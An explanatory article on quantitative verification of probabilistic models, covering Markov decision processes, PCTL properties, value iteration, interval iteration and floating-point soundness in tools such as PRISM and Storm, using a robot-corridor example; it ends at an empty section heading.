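# Quantitative verification of probabilistic and timed models: what the tools can compute and where their maturity ends

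## What does a quantitative verification tool take in, and what does it return?

Quantitative verification is the automatic analysis of mathematical models that include chance, cost or time. It is a branch of formal verification, which checks a model of a system against a precisely stated requirement, ideally over every behaviour the model allows. Classical formal verification answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a server always eventually answers a request. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* (Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these from questions about reliability, response time or power consumption, which need numerical answers. For example, an engineer may already know that a wireless network can lose messages but need to know how often it will.

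A quantitative verification tool takes in a model and a property, which is a question about the model written in a formal notation. It returns a number, or a verdict on whether that number meets a threshold, and in many cases a strategy that achieves it. The best-known tools are PRISM, Storm, the Modest Toolset and UPPAAL. Their answers describe the model, which may differ from the real system. If the model has a sensor failing once in a thousand readings and the real sensor fails once in fifty, the tool will compute a number that is correct for the model but not for the real sensor.

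### States, chances and choices

A state describes everything about the modelled system's present that matters for what can happen next, and the state space is the set of all possible states. In a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), the system moves from state to state in steps, and each state has fixed probabilities for its successors, regardless of how the system reached it. Snakes and ladders is a Markov chain because the players only throw the die and move, without making any choices.

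Most systems also involve decisions. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds them. In each state someone or something picks an action, and the next state is then determined by chance. For example, a robot at the start of a corridor has to reach the far end and can go fast or slow.

| Action | Time | Done | Back at the start | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 1 minute | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| slow | 3 minutes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

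The model has three states: start, done and crash. Whenever the robot returns to the start, it chooses again. Once it is done or has crashed, it stays in that state and no more time counts. The probability of crashing after choosing "fast" at the start is written P(start, fast, crash) = 0.05, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes add up to 1. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes such models in layers of states, choices and branches, and the tools store them internally in much the same way. Here the start state has two choices, "fast" with three branches and "slow" with two. A Markov chain is an MDP with one choice per state.

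The model attaches no probability to the choice between fast and slow. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The PRISM manual recommends MDPs both for decisions that the user wants to optimise and for an environment or scheduler whose behaviour is unknown. The user computes the best result any sequence of choices can produce in the first case, and the worst in the second. Security analysts also compute the worst result, with an attacker making the choices.

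A policy is a rule that resolves every choice. "Always go fast" is a memoryless policy because it depends only on the current state, while "go fast once, and slow after any failure" needs memory. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. Under "always go fast", each attempt from the start ends in done, start or crash with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

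Two quantities carry most of the field. The reachability probability is the probability of ever entering a given set of target states, here for instance the crash state. The expected reward is the average total of some quantity that the system collects until it reaches a target. "Reward" is the customary word even where the quantity is a cost; in the corridor it is time, 1 for each fast attempt and 3 for each slow one. Both quantities depend on the policy in an MDP, so a tool reports the maximum or the minimum over all policies. For a target set T the maximum reads

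Pmax(F T) = max over all policies σ of Pr^σ(F T),

where F stands for "eventually" and Pr^σ is the probability in the Markov chain that σ produces.

### Putting the question

Users write properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. The standard one for Markov chains and MDPs is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. In the notation that PRISM's *The P operator* documents, a safety requirement for the robot could be

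`P<0.01 [ F "crash" ]`

which reads: the probability of ever reaching a crash is below 1%. In an MDP this statement is true only if it holds for all policies, including reckless ones. A second requirement,

`P>=0.95 [ F<=3 "done" ]`

reads: with probability at least 95%, the robot is done within three steps. The bound counts transitions, and three attempts at the corridor can take anything from three minutes to nine. Deadlines in minutes need either a bound on the accumulated reward or a model with clocks.

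A PCTL statement can also contain other PCTL statements. Hahn and colleagues give the example of requiring that the system certainly reaches, within n steps, a state from which the probability of ever becoming unsafe is less than one in a billion.

If the user replaces the threshold with a question mark, the tool returns the number. `Pmax=? [ F "done" ]` returns the highest probability of reaching the end of the corridor under any policy, and `Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]` returns the lowest probability of a crash. The user might also want to know the lowest average number of minutes before the episode ends, in success or in a crash, and whether the quickest policy is also the safest. Other questions might be how likely the robot is to finish within five minutes, or how much the answers change if the true crash probability is 0.07. With a threshold, however, the tool can stop as soon as its approximation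 is good enough to prove or refute the bound, which may be long before it has the exact value.

### From model to number to policy

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into building the model, checking it, and extracting diagnostic information. Its running example is Orchard, a cooperative board game. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and a raven starts five steps away. The players throw a die with six equally likely faces. A fruit face lets them pick one piece of that fruit, if any is left. The basket face lets them choose which fruit to pick, and the raven face moves the raven one step closer. The players win if they clear the trees before the raven arrives.

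The modeller describes such a game with a few variables (the fruit on each tree, the raven's distance, the last throw) and the rules that change them. The tool then generates every state reachable from the initial one. The textual PRISM language is the de facto standard for such descriptions, and several other tools read it. Volk and colleagues write the game both in PRISM and in Python with the Stormvogel library.

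States add up quickly. There are 624 ways for the trees to hold some fruit and 5 possible distances for the raven, so a running game has 3,120 possible situations. Each occurs once before the throw and once for each of the six faces, which makes 21,840 states. Another 629 states describe finished games, for a total of 22,469. A smaller version with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away has 90 states.

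Storm then translates the property into a system of equations, which it solves numerically to get a value for every state of the game. From the initial state, the highest achievable probability of winning is 0.5712 in the small version and 0.6314 in the full one. The full game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on the players' choices.

Storm can also return the policy that achieves the winning probability. The players have a choice only when the die shows the basket. Suppose this happens in the small game when one tree has two pieces left, the other has one, and the raven is two steps away. If the players pick from the fuller tree, they win with probability 19/24, or about 0.79. If they empty the other tree, the probability is 20/27, or about 0.74, because one face of the die is useless from then on.

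For the full game, the policy is a table with an entry for each state, which is too long to read in practice. Volk and colleagues first compressed it into a decision tree with 15 layers. They then added conditions of the form "this tree has the most fruit left" and had the software search for a policy that a small tree can express. Within a minute it found one, which is to pick from the fullest tree. They also put the computed policy back into the model to calculate a different property. Under the policy that is best for winning, the players collect all the cherries with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 under a policy optimized only for collecting cherries. Much practical use of these tools is iterative in this way, with one result leading to a changed model or a new question.

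A workflow can combine several tools to use the strengths of each. Until recently, transferring the state space between them was hard because each tool had its own slow text format. The developers of the main tools have now agreed on a common binary format called UMB, described in a paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues. In one of their demonstrations, Storm generated a model of an attack on Bitcoin and reduced it from 11,475 states to 7,551, taking under three seconds in total. The Modest Toolset's model checker, mcsta, then loaded the file and computed the probability of reaching a target within a time limit in 13 seconds. Storm's own algorithm for that computation had produced no result when the developers stopped it after two minutes.

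### Exploring all states or sampling some runs

Storm analyzes Orchard by probabilistic model checking, which means it builds all or part of the state space and computes the answer numerically. Statistical model checking instead simulates n random runs of the game and uses the share that satisfy the property as an estimate p̂ of the true probability p. Hahn and colleagues distinguish the two methods by their guarantees. Model checking can guarantee that the result lies within, say, 0.001 of the true value. Simulation can guarantee only that an error larger than ε has a probability below δ, and smaller values of ε and δ require more runs. However, simulation needs the same small amount of memory however many states the model has, while a model checker may run out. Simulation does not apply directly to models with open choices, because someone must decide how the players use the basket before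 a run can start. It also works poorly for very rare events.

### Where the tools come from

The first quantitative verification algorithms date from the 1980s. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces them to concerns about randomised algorithms, which make random choices as they run. These had been hard to prove correct by hand, especially when several processes run at once. The early methods computed the probability that such a program meets a specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes properties of single runs. PCTL followed soon after, motivated partly by the performance and reliability of computer networks.

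In the late 1990s, researchers extended PCTL to continuous-time Markov chains (CTMCs), in which an exponentially distributed delay precedes each move. The resulting logic, CSL, can express the requirement that a server takes more than one second to respond with probability at most 0.02. Researchers then added rewards to represent quantities like power consumption. Later, interest in MDPs shifted from checking a given design towards computing a good policy for it, and models with clocks made it possible to represent deadlines. More recent work covers players with opposing aims, policies that see only part of the state, and probabilities that are themselves uncertain.

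Numerical results from a model checker can support a mathematical conjecture. In 2005 McIver and Morgan studied a randomised algorithm by which a ring of computers recovers from a faulty configuration. They conjectured which starting configurations take longest on average, and supported the conjecture with probabilistic model checking. Model checking could not prove the conjecture for every ring size, because a model checker handles one size at a time. Other researchers took more than ten years to prove it.

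UPPAAL is the oldest of the four tools; its developers published an overview in 1997. It began with timed automata, which have clocks but no probabilities, and later added statistical model checking and strategy synthesis. PRISM appeared around 2002 at the University of Birmingham and is now developed mainly at Oxford. A 2006 journal article gives a full account of the Modest language, and a 2014 paper describes its toolset, which combines the model checker mcsta with a simulator named modes. Storm is about ten years old and has a reputation for speed.

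The tools were hard to compare because there were many of them, with many input languages, so in 2019 their developers started QComp, the Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models. They describe it as a friendly competition and do not produce an overall ranking. Its models come from a public collection, the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set.

Nine tools took part in the first edition of QComp, which covered five types of model and basic properties such as reachability probabilities and expected rewards. The organisers assessed versatility and usability as well as speed. The 2020 edition focused on correctness. Some tools return exact fractions and others return approximations or statistical estimates, and comparing their running times means little if this difference is ignored, so QComp used separate tracks for different kinds of guarantee. Each tool had 30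 minutes per model on a desktop computer with 12 gigabytes of memory. The organisers had also hoped to compare tools on LTL that year, but did not.

The third edition, in 2023, added LTL. Its report, *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), treats support for basic properties of basic models as mature and focuses on what many applications need beyond that: LTL, the search for suitable parameter values, stochastic games and partially observable MDPs.

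QComp has not had a fourth edition as of December 2026. In June, Andriushchenko and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the earlier editions, still cited the 2023 report as the latest. The next opportunity for one may be TOOLympics, a gathering of tool competitions that hosted QComp in 2019 and 2023. According to *Competitions of Research Tools* (Huisman, 2024), the TOOLympics organisers planned to hold it again in 2027.

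## How are probabilities and expected rewards computed?

The corridor model is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the robot always goes fast, which makes the model a Markov chain, and let x be the probability that it ever crashes from the start. The first attempt ends in a crash with probability 0.05. With probability 0.15 the robot is back at the start, where its chance of crashing is x again. So

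x = 0.05 + 0.15x,

which gives x = 0.05/0.85 = 0.0588. The same reasoning gives the expected time t until the run ends, in success or in a crash. Each attempt takes a minute and 15% of attempts lead to another one, so t = 1 + 0.15t, and t = 1/0.85, or about 1.18 minutes. A robot that always goes slow never crashes. Its equation is t = 3 + 0.10t, which gives 3.33 minutes.

A tool does this for all states at once. For a Markov chain and a target set T, it sets up one equation for each state s:

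x(s) = 1, if s is in T

x(s) = 0, if no path leads from s to T

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), otherwise, summing over the successors s′.

The second line is needed because the equations can have many solutions without it. The "done" state only leads back to itself, so its equation would be x(done) = x(done), which any number satisfies. If the chain is certain to reach the target, expected rewards satisfy similar equations, with e(s) = 0 in the target and e(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · e(s′) elsewhere, where r(s) is the reward collected on leaving s.

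Many other properties reduce to these two calculations. When one PCTL formula contains another, the tool evaluates the inner formula first. For example, to check that the system reaches a sufficiently safe state within n steps, it computes the probability of ever becoming unsafe from each state. It then labels the states where that probability is low enough and uses them as the target of a second calculation.

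### Choosing an action in every state

In an MDP each action has its own sum, and the tool takes the best or the worst of them. The results are the Bellman equations. Outside the states with a fixed value, the equation for a maximum probability is

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

and the one for a minimum expected reward is

e(s) = min over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · e(s′) ].

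The highest crash probability in the corridor satisfies x = max(0.05 + 0.15x, 0.10x), where the first term is for "fast" and the second for "slow". The solution is again 0.0588. The lowest expected time satisfies t = min(1 + 0.15t, 3 + 0.10t), and the solution is 1.18.

| Quantity, from the start | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.0588 | 0 |
| Probability of "done" | 0.9412 | 1 |
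| Expected minutes until the run ends | 1.18 | 3.33 |

In every row of the table, the two policies give the lowest and highest values that any policy can achieve. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011) explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that the minimum and maximum reachability probabilities can each always be achieved by a memoryless policy that makes no random choices. The same is true of the expected reward until a target.

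The requirement `P<0.01 [ F "crash" ]` fails because it must hold for every policy, and "always fast" crashes with probability 0.0588. The quickest policy is not the safest. Some tools can minimise time subject to a cap on the crash probability, but this multi-objective query is harder.

Larger models have too many policies to compare one by one. Orchard has more than 10^1500 memoryless policies, because the players have a choice in nearly every situation where the die shows the basket. The tools instead use three standard methods: value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming.

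### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess, usually 0 for every state outside the target, and inserts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations. The results are the next guess. For the corridor, the first rounds are:

| Round | Highest crash probability | Lowest expected minutes until the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0575 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.058625 | 1.1725 |
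| 4 | 0.058794 | 1.175875 |
| Exact value | 0.058824 | 1.176471 |

The number in round n is the highest probability of crashing within n steps. These numbers approach the exact answer but generally never reach it, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to stop once the numbers barely change, but this can give wrong answers.

In this example each round reduces the error to 15% of what it was, because 15% of fast attempts lead back to the start. If 99% of them did, each round would remove only 1% of the error. The number of rounds can therefore depend much more on a model's loops than on its size. Forejt and colleagues measured 70,681 rounds and 369 seconds for one property of a randomised consensus protocol model with 166,016 states. A network protocol model with 1.46 million states needed 118 rounds and under four seconds.

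A common improvement is Gauss–Seidel value iteration, in which the tool uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round. This halved the number of rounds for the consensus protocol. This method also makes the order of the states matter. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) found that value iteration took two to eight times as long when they shuffled the states. By default, Storm and mcsta start with the states furthest from the initial one, so that information about the target travels backwards quickly.

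Value iteration is also standard in operations research and reinforcement learning, where rewards are usually discounted, so a reward one step later counts for, say, 0.9 of its value. Discounting guarantees that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round. Verification normally does not discount rewards, since a crash on the hundredth attempt is as bad as one on the first. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* documents an optional discount.

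### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration improves a policy instead of a list of numbers. Suppose the aim is to minimise the expected time until the run ends, and the first policy is "always slow". The tool solves the resulting Markov chain and gets 3.33 minutes. It then checks whether a different first action would help. Going fast once and then following the old policy takes 1 + 0.15 × 3.33 = 1.5 minutes, so the policy becomes "always fast". Solving the new chain gives 1.18 minutes. Going slow once would now take 3 + 0.10 × 1.18 = 3.12 minutes, so the policy stays the same and the tool stops.

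Each round produces a strictly better policy and there are finitely many policies, so the method must end. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) attributes the method to Howard (1960) and notes that it tends to need far fewer rounds than value iteration but more work in each. In the consensus example, Forejt and colleagues' program examined only six policies but still took 196 seconds, about as long as Gauss–Seidel value iteration, because each policy required solving a large Markov chain.

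Linear programming replaces the maximum with inequalities. The highest crash probability x is at least as large as the value of each action, so the tool looks for the smallest x that satisfies

x ≥ 0.05 + 0.15x and x ≥ 0.10x.

The first inequality requires x ≥ 0.0588, and the second doesn't restrict x further. With many states, the tool minimises the sum of all the unknowns. To compute a minimum probability, it reverses the inequalities and maximises the sum. General-purpose solvers can handle such problems, and Volk and colleagues note that users like this approach because it lets them add constraints.

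Linear programming can solve these problems in time polynomial in the size of the model, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponentially long in the worst case. Hartmanns and colleagues compared the three methods on 80 problems, with a 15-minute limit for each. Storm's value iteration solved 74 correctly and got five wrong. The best linear programming solver, the commercial product Gurobi, solved 47 and got one wrong, although it did better with additional preprocessing. Policy iteration did well when a short run of value iteration supplied its first policy.

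The ranking changed on another set of 200 models, from an application that monitors systems while they run. These models have many transitions back to the initial state, and value iteration did clearly worse on them than the other two methods. Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that no single method is best, and they advise users with a slow model to try a few configurations before accepting the default. The choice hardly matters for a model the size of Orchard, which Volk and colleagues solved in 0.015 seconds with value iteration and 0.24 seconds with policy iteration.

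### What the tools settle before the arithmetic

Some answers require no arithmetic because they depend only on which transitions are possible. To find the states that cannot reach a target under any policy, the tool works backwards from the target states, repeatedly adding every state with an action that might lead into the set. The states never added have maximum probability 0.

For a minimum probability, the tool adds a state only if all of its actions can lead into the set. With "crash" as the target, the start state stays out because "slow" cannot lead to a crash, so the lowest crash probability is exactly 0. A similar search shows that the highest probability of "done" is exactly 1, because "slow" leads only to "done" or back to the start, and every attempt has a chance of success. These answers would be the same if slow attempts failed 99% of the time.

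This analysis is often much faster than the numerical part, and it reduces rounding errors. But Hartmanns and colleagues were surprised to find that it made mcsta consistently slower on some problems.

The tool also looks for end components, which are parts of an MDP where a policy can stay forever. More precisely, an end component is a set of states with a selection of their actions. The selected actions never lead out of the set, and they can lead from each state in it to every other. In the corridor, "done" and "crash" are end components, but neither causes a problem.

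Now suppose that the robot can also wait at the start, and that waiting costs no time in the model. The start state with the action "wait" is then an end component too, and the equation for the shortest expected time becomes

t = min(1 + 0.15t, 3 + 0.10t, t).

Every number from 0 to 1.18 solves this equation. Value iteration starting from 0 stays at 0, although no policy can finish the run in zero minutes. The correct answer is 1.18, and tools find it by removing zero-reward end components or merging each into a single state.

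Waiting can also lead to a wrong policy. The highest probability of reaching "done" is 1 from the start and still 1 after waiting, so "wait" looks as good as "slow". But a robot that chooses "wait" every time never reaches "done". Forejt and colleagues' version of value iteration avoids this by changing an action only if the new one is strictly better.

### When the answer is infinity

A user who wants to know how long the robot takes to reach the far end might ask for

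`R{"time"}max=? [ F "done" ]`

and PRISM will return infinity. This is surprising because runs are short: even under the slow policy they last 3.33 minutes on average. The reason is a convention. If the probability of reaching the target is below 1, PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite. "Always fast" misses "done" in 5.88% of runs, so its expected time to "done" is infinite.

PRISM's FAQ describes this as a design choice. A run that never reaches its target usually goes on forever and keeps collecting reward, as when a program hangs and time keeps passing. The corridor is an exception because time stops counting after a crash. In an MDP, the maximum expected reward is finite exactly when every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the minimum is finite exactly when at least one policy does.

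The convention can also change which policy is best. The minimum expected time to "done" is 3.33 minutes, achieved by always going slow, because any policy that ever risks a fast attempt has an infinite value. If the target is either ending,

`R{"time"}min=? [ F "done" | "crash" ]`

the answer is 1.18 minutes and the best policy is to go fast. This second query is usually the one to ask when runs can fail, together with a separate query for the probability of failure. A low expected time is no achievement if the runs are short because the robot crashes.

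Another option is the conditional expectation, which is the expected time among successful runs only. For "always fast" it is also 1.18 minutes, because crashes and successes take equally long here. Tool support for conditional measures is less consistent. Volk and colleagues use Storm to show that the best chance of winning Orchard falls from 0.63 to 0.32 given that the raven ever gets within one step of the orchard. Conditional expected rewards are much harder to compute for MDPs than for Markov chains, and a 2017 PRISM extension supported them only for Markov chains.

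The statistical model checker PLASMA Lab does not follow PRISM's convention, according to PLASMA Lab's *Reward estimation for MDPs*, so the same question can have a finite answer in one tool and an infinite answer in the other.

PRISM's total reward, written `C`, has no target and adds up rewards forever. In the PRISM user forum post *Rewards & Properties Expressions*, Sarwar (2024) asked why the total number of lane changes in a model kept coming out as infinity. A total is infinite whenever the model has a positive chance of collecting rewards at a steady rate forever. Limiting the number of steps avoids this problem. For example, `C<=100` is the reward collected in the first 100 steps, which is always finite.

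### Limits on steps, time and cost

Probabilities with a step limit are easy to compute, because n rounds of value iteration give the exact answer for n steps, apart from rounding. For example, `P>=0.95 [ F<=3 "done" ]` requires the probability of reaching "done" within three steps to be at least 0.95. The lowest probability is 0.80 within one step, 0.92 within two and 0.938 within three, so the requirement fails.

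A limit on minutes is a limit on accumulated reward. To find the best chance of success within five minutes,

`Pmax=? [ F{"time"}<=5 "done" ]`

the tool needs a value for each state and each amount of time left. It starts with the smallest amount and works upwards. With one minute left, only a fast attempt can finish in time. With four, a slow attempt succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise leaves one minute for a fast one, which gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98.

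| Minutes left | Best chance of "done" in time | Best action now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | fast |
| 2 | 0.920 | fast |
| 3 | 0.938 | fast |
| 4 | 0.980 | slow |
| 5 | 0.992 | slow |

With five minutes, the robot should go slow first and then, if it ends up back at the start, go fast twice. This policy succeeds in time with probability 0.992, compared with 0.941 for always going fast and 0.900 for always going slow. The best choice depends on how much time is left, so a memoryless policy is no longer enough.

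A limit on accumulated reward also makes the calculation larger, because the tool may need a separate value for each amount that could remain before the limit is reached. If the reward grows in steps of one, a limit of 5,000 can mean thousands of values per state. Even so, *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2020) lists limits on time and reward among the basic properties, which more than one tool can compute.

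The user may instead know the required probability and want the smallest budget that achieves it, which is called a quantile. In the table, a 95% chance of success requires four minutes and a 99% chance requires five. If the robot always goes fast, it crashes too often to reach a 95% chance in any amount of time, so the quantile is infinite.

*Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) shows how to compute quantiles, such as the smallest energy budget that lets a system complete all its tasks with probability above 98%, even in the worst case. Ummels and Baier took up the problem after colleagues who build operating systems told them that this was the natural way to pose such questions. Their algorithm tries one budget after another, and they prove how far it must search before it can conclude that no budget is enough.

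For MDPs, this search can take exponential time. For Markov chains with whole-number rewards, the running time grows polynomially with the number of states and the size of the largest reward, so if the reward is elapsed time, measuring it in milliseconds instead of seconds can make the problem much harder. If the required probability is 0 or 1, a much simpler method, similar to a shortest-path search, is enough.

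### What an average can hide

Bounded queries and quantiles are worth the extra work when rare outcomes matter. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two emergency valves. The first always closes in 10 seconds. The second closes in 1 second with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 it jams and takes 801 seconds, more than 13 minutes. Its expected closing time is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 801 = 9 seconds.

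A tool that minimises the expected time will therefore choose the second valve. This answers the question correctly, but the second valve is a bad choice if the tank overflows after a minute. The 99% quantile is also lower for the second valve, at 1 second against 10, because the jam affects only quantiles above 99%. It is safer to compute the probability that the valve is still open after 60 seconds, which is 0 for the first valve and 0.01 for the second.

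## How accurate are the numbers?

The accuracy of a value iteration result depends on when the tool stops. Tools usually stop once no state's value has changed between two successive rounds by more than a small fraction α of itself, and then report the latest values. Budde and colleagues note that PRISM's default for α is 10^-6. This does not guarantee that the result is accurate to one part in a million.

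### Small changes, large errors

Suppose that a machine finishes its job in any given second with probability 0.000001, breaks down with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. It will certainly do one or the other in the end, and the two are equally likely, so the probability of success is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0, and after n rounds its value is

x(n) = 0.5 · (1 − 0.999998^n).

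The first round adds 0.000001 and each later round adds slightly less. After about 550,000 rounds the value is 0.333 and the latest round has added about a third of a millionth, which is one millionth of the value, so the tool stops. If the rule applied the same threshold to the absolute change instead of the relative change, the tool would stop within two rounds and report a probability of about 0.000001 or 0.000002.

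The user wants to know how far the numbers still are from the true answer, but the change in a round only measures how fast they are moving. In the corridor, each round leaves 15% of the error, so the remaining error is only 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, times the last change. In the machine example, each round leaves 99.9998% of the error, so the remaining error is about 500,000 times the last change. A smaller α would help, but it would have to be about 2 × 10^-12 to bring the relative error in the machine example down to one millionth, and the user would need to know the true answer, or at least the speed of convergence, to choose that value.

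The error can also make a system look safer than it is. Value iteration starts from below, so apart from rounding it underestimates probabilities, including those of failure. The tool would report 0.333 for a breakdown as well, and the requirement `P<0.4 [ F "breakdown" ]` would pass although the true probability is 0.5. In this case the user could detect the error by asking for both probabilities, because they should add up to 1 but the reported values add up to 0.667.

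*Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) reports that probabilistic model checkers used this rule for roughly a decade before Haddad and Monmege published a concrete counterexample in 2014. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) points out that the problem also affects practical benchmarks. But the rule works well on many models. For the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that the results of value iteration and policy iteration differed by less than 10^-8. When they loosened the precision setting from 10^-6 to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 instead of 0.6314.

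### Adding an upper bound

Interval iteration repairs the stopping rule by running value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The second run starts from 1 for every state that can reach the target and applies the same Bellman equations. The true value always lies between the two, so the tool can stop when the gap is small enough. For the highest crash probability in the corridor, the first rounds are:

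| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.0575 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.058625 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.058794 | 0.0593 |

If the user only wants to know whether a requirement holds, a few rounds may be enough. The first round refutes `P<0.01 [ F "crash" ]`, since the lower bound is 0.05, and the third proves `P<0.07 [ F "crash" ]`.

In the machine example, the bounds after 550,000 rounds are 0.333 and 0.667, so the tool continues. The gap after n rounds is 0.999998^n, which falls to 10^-6 after about 6.9 million rounds. That is more than twelve times as many rounds as with the unsound rule, and each round updates two values. Haddad and Monmege designed a benchmark with a similar difficulty, which Hartmanns reports has only 41 states but needs 7 million rounds.

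*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of rounds. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which a run from any state, under any policy, has some chance of ending. The run ends within every I steps with probability at least η^I, so every I rounds multiply the gap by at most 1 − η^I. For the machine, with η = 10^-6 and I = 1, this guarantees a gap of at most 10^-6 after 13.8 million rounds, twice the actual number. With η = 0.1 and I = 10, the same guarantee takes more than a trillion rounds. Most models converge far faster than the bound guarantees.

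Interval iteration needs some preparation in an MDP because of end components, the parts of a model where a policy can stay forever. Suppose again that the robot can wait at the start. The upper bound u for the highest crash probability then follows the rule

u = max(0.05 + 0.15u, 0.10u, u),

and since it starts at 1, it stays at 1. The lower bound still approaches 0.0588, but the gap never closes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that in general MDPs the upper bound often stays at this trivial value.

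The remedy depends on what the tool is computing. For a maximum probability, the tool merges each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. Merging doesn't change the result because a policy can get from any state in the component to any other with probability 1, so all of them have the same maximum. For a minimum probability, a policy can avoid the target by staying in the component, so the tool sets the value of all its states to 0, unless the component is the target itself. For an expected reward, the tool must also first compute an upper bound to start from, because an expected reward, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

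### Two faster methods

*Sound Value Iteration* replaces the second run with a different calculation. After k rounds the tool knows the probability a of reaching the target within k steps. It also computes the probability b that the run is still undecided after k steps, meaning that it has not reached the target but still can. If x is the true value, the machine example gives

x = a + b · x,

because an undecided machine is back where it began. After a single round a = 0.000001 and b = 0.999998, so x = 0.000001/0.000002 = 0.5. The method has the exact answer after one round instead of 6.9 million. Larger models rarely allow this, since an undecided run may be in any of many states with different values. The tool then takes the smallest and the largest value of a/(1 − b) over those states as bounds on what an undecided run can still achieve, and continues until the resulting interval is narrow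 enough.

Plain value iteration is usually right, and *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) builds on this. The method runs value iteration with the usual stopping rule, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and then tries to prove the guess by applying the Bellman equations once to the guessed values. If no value goes up, further rounds could not raise them either, and they would converge to a solution of the equations. The true probabilities are the smallest solution, so the guess must be an upper bound.

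For the machine, the first guess would be 0.333334. Another round raises it slightly, so the proof fails and the tool goes back to iterating. Such a guess succeeds after about 6.6 million rounds, when the lower value is within a millionth of 0.5. Hartmanns and Kaminski's method saves work because most of these rounds update one value per state instead of two. It also doesn't need to transform the state space in advance, and it works for expected rewards as well as probabilities.

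*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that guesses a state's value within its current bounds and checks whether the guess is too low or too high. Each check at least halves the interval between the bounds.

### Fractions and floating-point numbers

A tool can avoid approximation by calculating with fractions. Value iteration is poorly suited to this because each round makes the fractions longer. The exact crash probability in the corridor under "always fast" is 1/17, but the successive values are 1/20, 23/400, 469/8000 and 9407/160000. Policy iteration suits fractions better because it solves a system of equations for each policy. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) observes that the result is exact if both the solving and the search for a better policy use exact arithmetic.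 However, exact methods are usually much slower and do not scale to the largest models.

Most tools therefore use 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. They can represent 1/2 and 7/8 exactly but not 1/10, and the processor rounds the result of every operation to a nearby representable number. Hartmanns gives the example of an American Patriot missile battery in 1991, whose clock multiplied by a rounded version of 1/10. After 100 hours, the accumulated error put the battery's calculated position for an incoming missile more than half a kilometre from the true one. The battery failed to intercept the missile, and 28 people died.

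Hartmanns tested the model checkers on a small Markov chain, adapted from a paper by Wimmer and colleagues, by asking whether the probability of reaching a target is at most 1/2. The true probability is 1/2 + 10^-18, so the correct answer is no, but the nearest floating-point number is 0.5. PRISM 4.7 and Storm 1.6.4 answered yes with their default settings. Storm gave the same wrong answer when Hartmanns requested a sound algorithm, as did mcsta 3.1 with interval iteration. PRISM's answer with interval iteration depended on the requested precision. Storm and PRISM answered correctly when they used fractions.

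A difference of 10^-18 rarely matters in itself. But when a protocol retries many times, ordinary probabilities can produce numbers that small, and some models are very sensitive to small differences. For example, the long-run behaviour of a random walk can change completely if its forward and backward steps are not equally likely.

Hartmanns solves this by controlling the direction of rounding. The processor rounds down when updating the lower bound and up when updating the upper bound. The interval then contains the true value regardless of how many rounding errors accumulate. It may stop shrinking before it reaches the requested width, in which case the tool returns the wider interval. For the small Markov chain, every version with safe rounding correctly reported that it could not decide.

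How much switching the rounding direction slows the computation depends on the hardware. In experiments with 31 benchmark problems on four computers, switching for every state roughly doubled the running time on a recent Intel laptop, and a less direct way of switching was far slower. The newer AVX-512 processor instructions let the program specify the direction for each operation, which almost eliminated the slowdown. On older processors, the program can update all lower bounds first and all upper bounds afterwards, so it switches only twice per iteration. Java, C# and Python give programmers no control over rounding, so Hartmanns wrote this part of mcsta in C.

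A correct interval does not settle a PCTL property if the property's threshold lies inside it. The tool should then either continue computing or answer "unknown". Hartmanns found no sign that PRISM, Storm or mcsta checked for this in 2021. Without the check, a tool can give a wrong answer, and when one formula contains another, an error in the inner result can spread to the outer one.

### How the tools did in 2020

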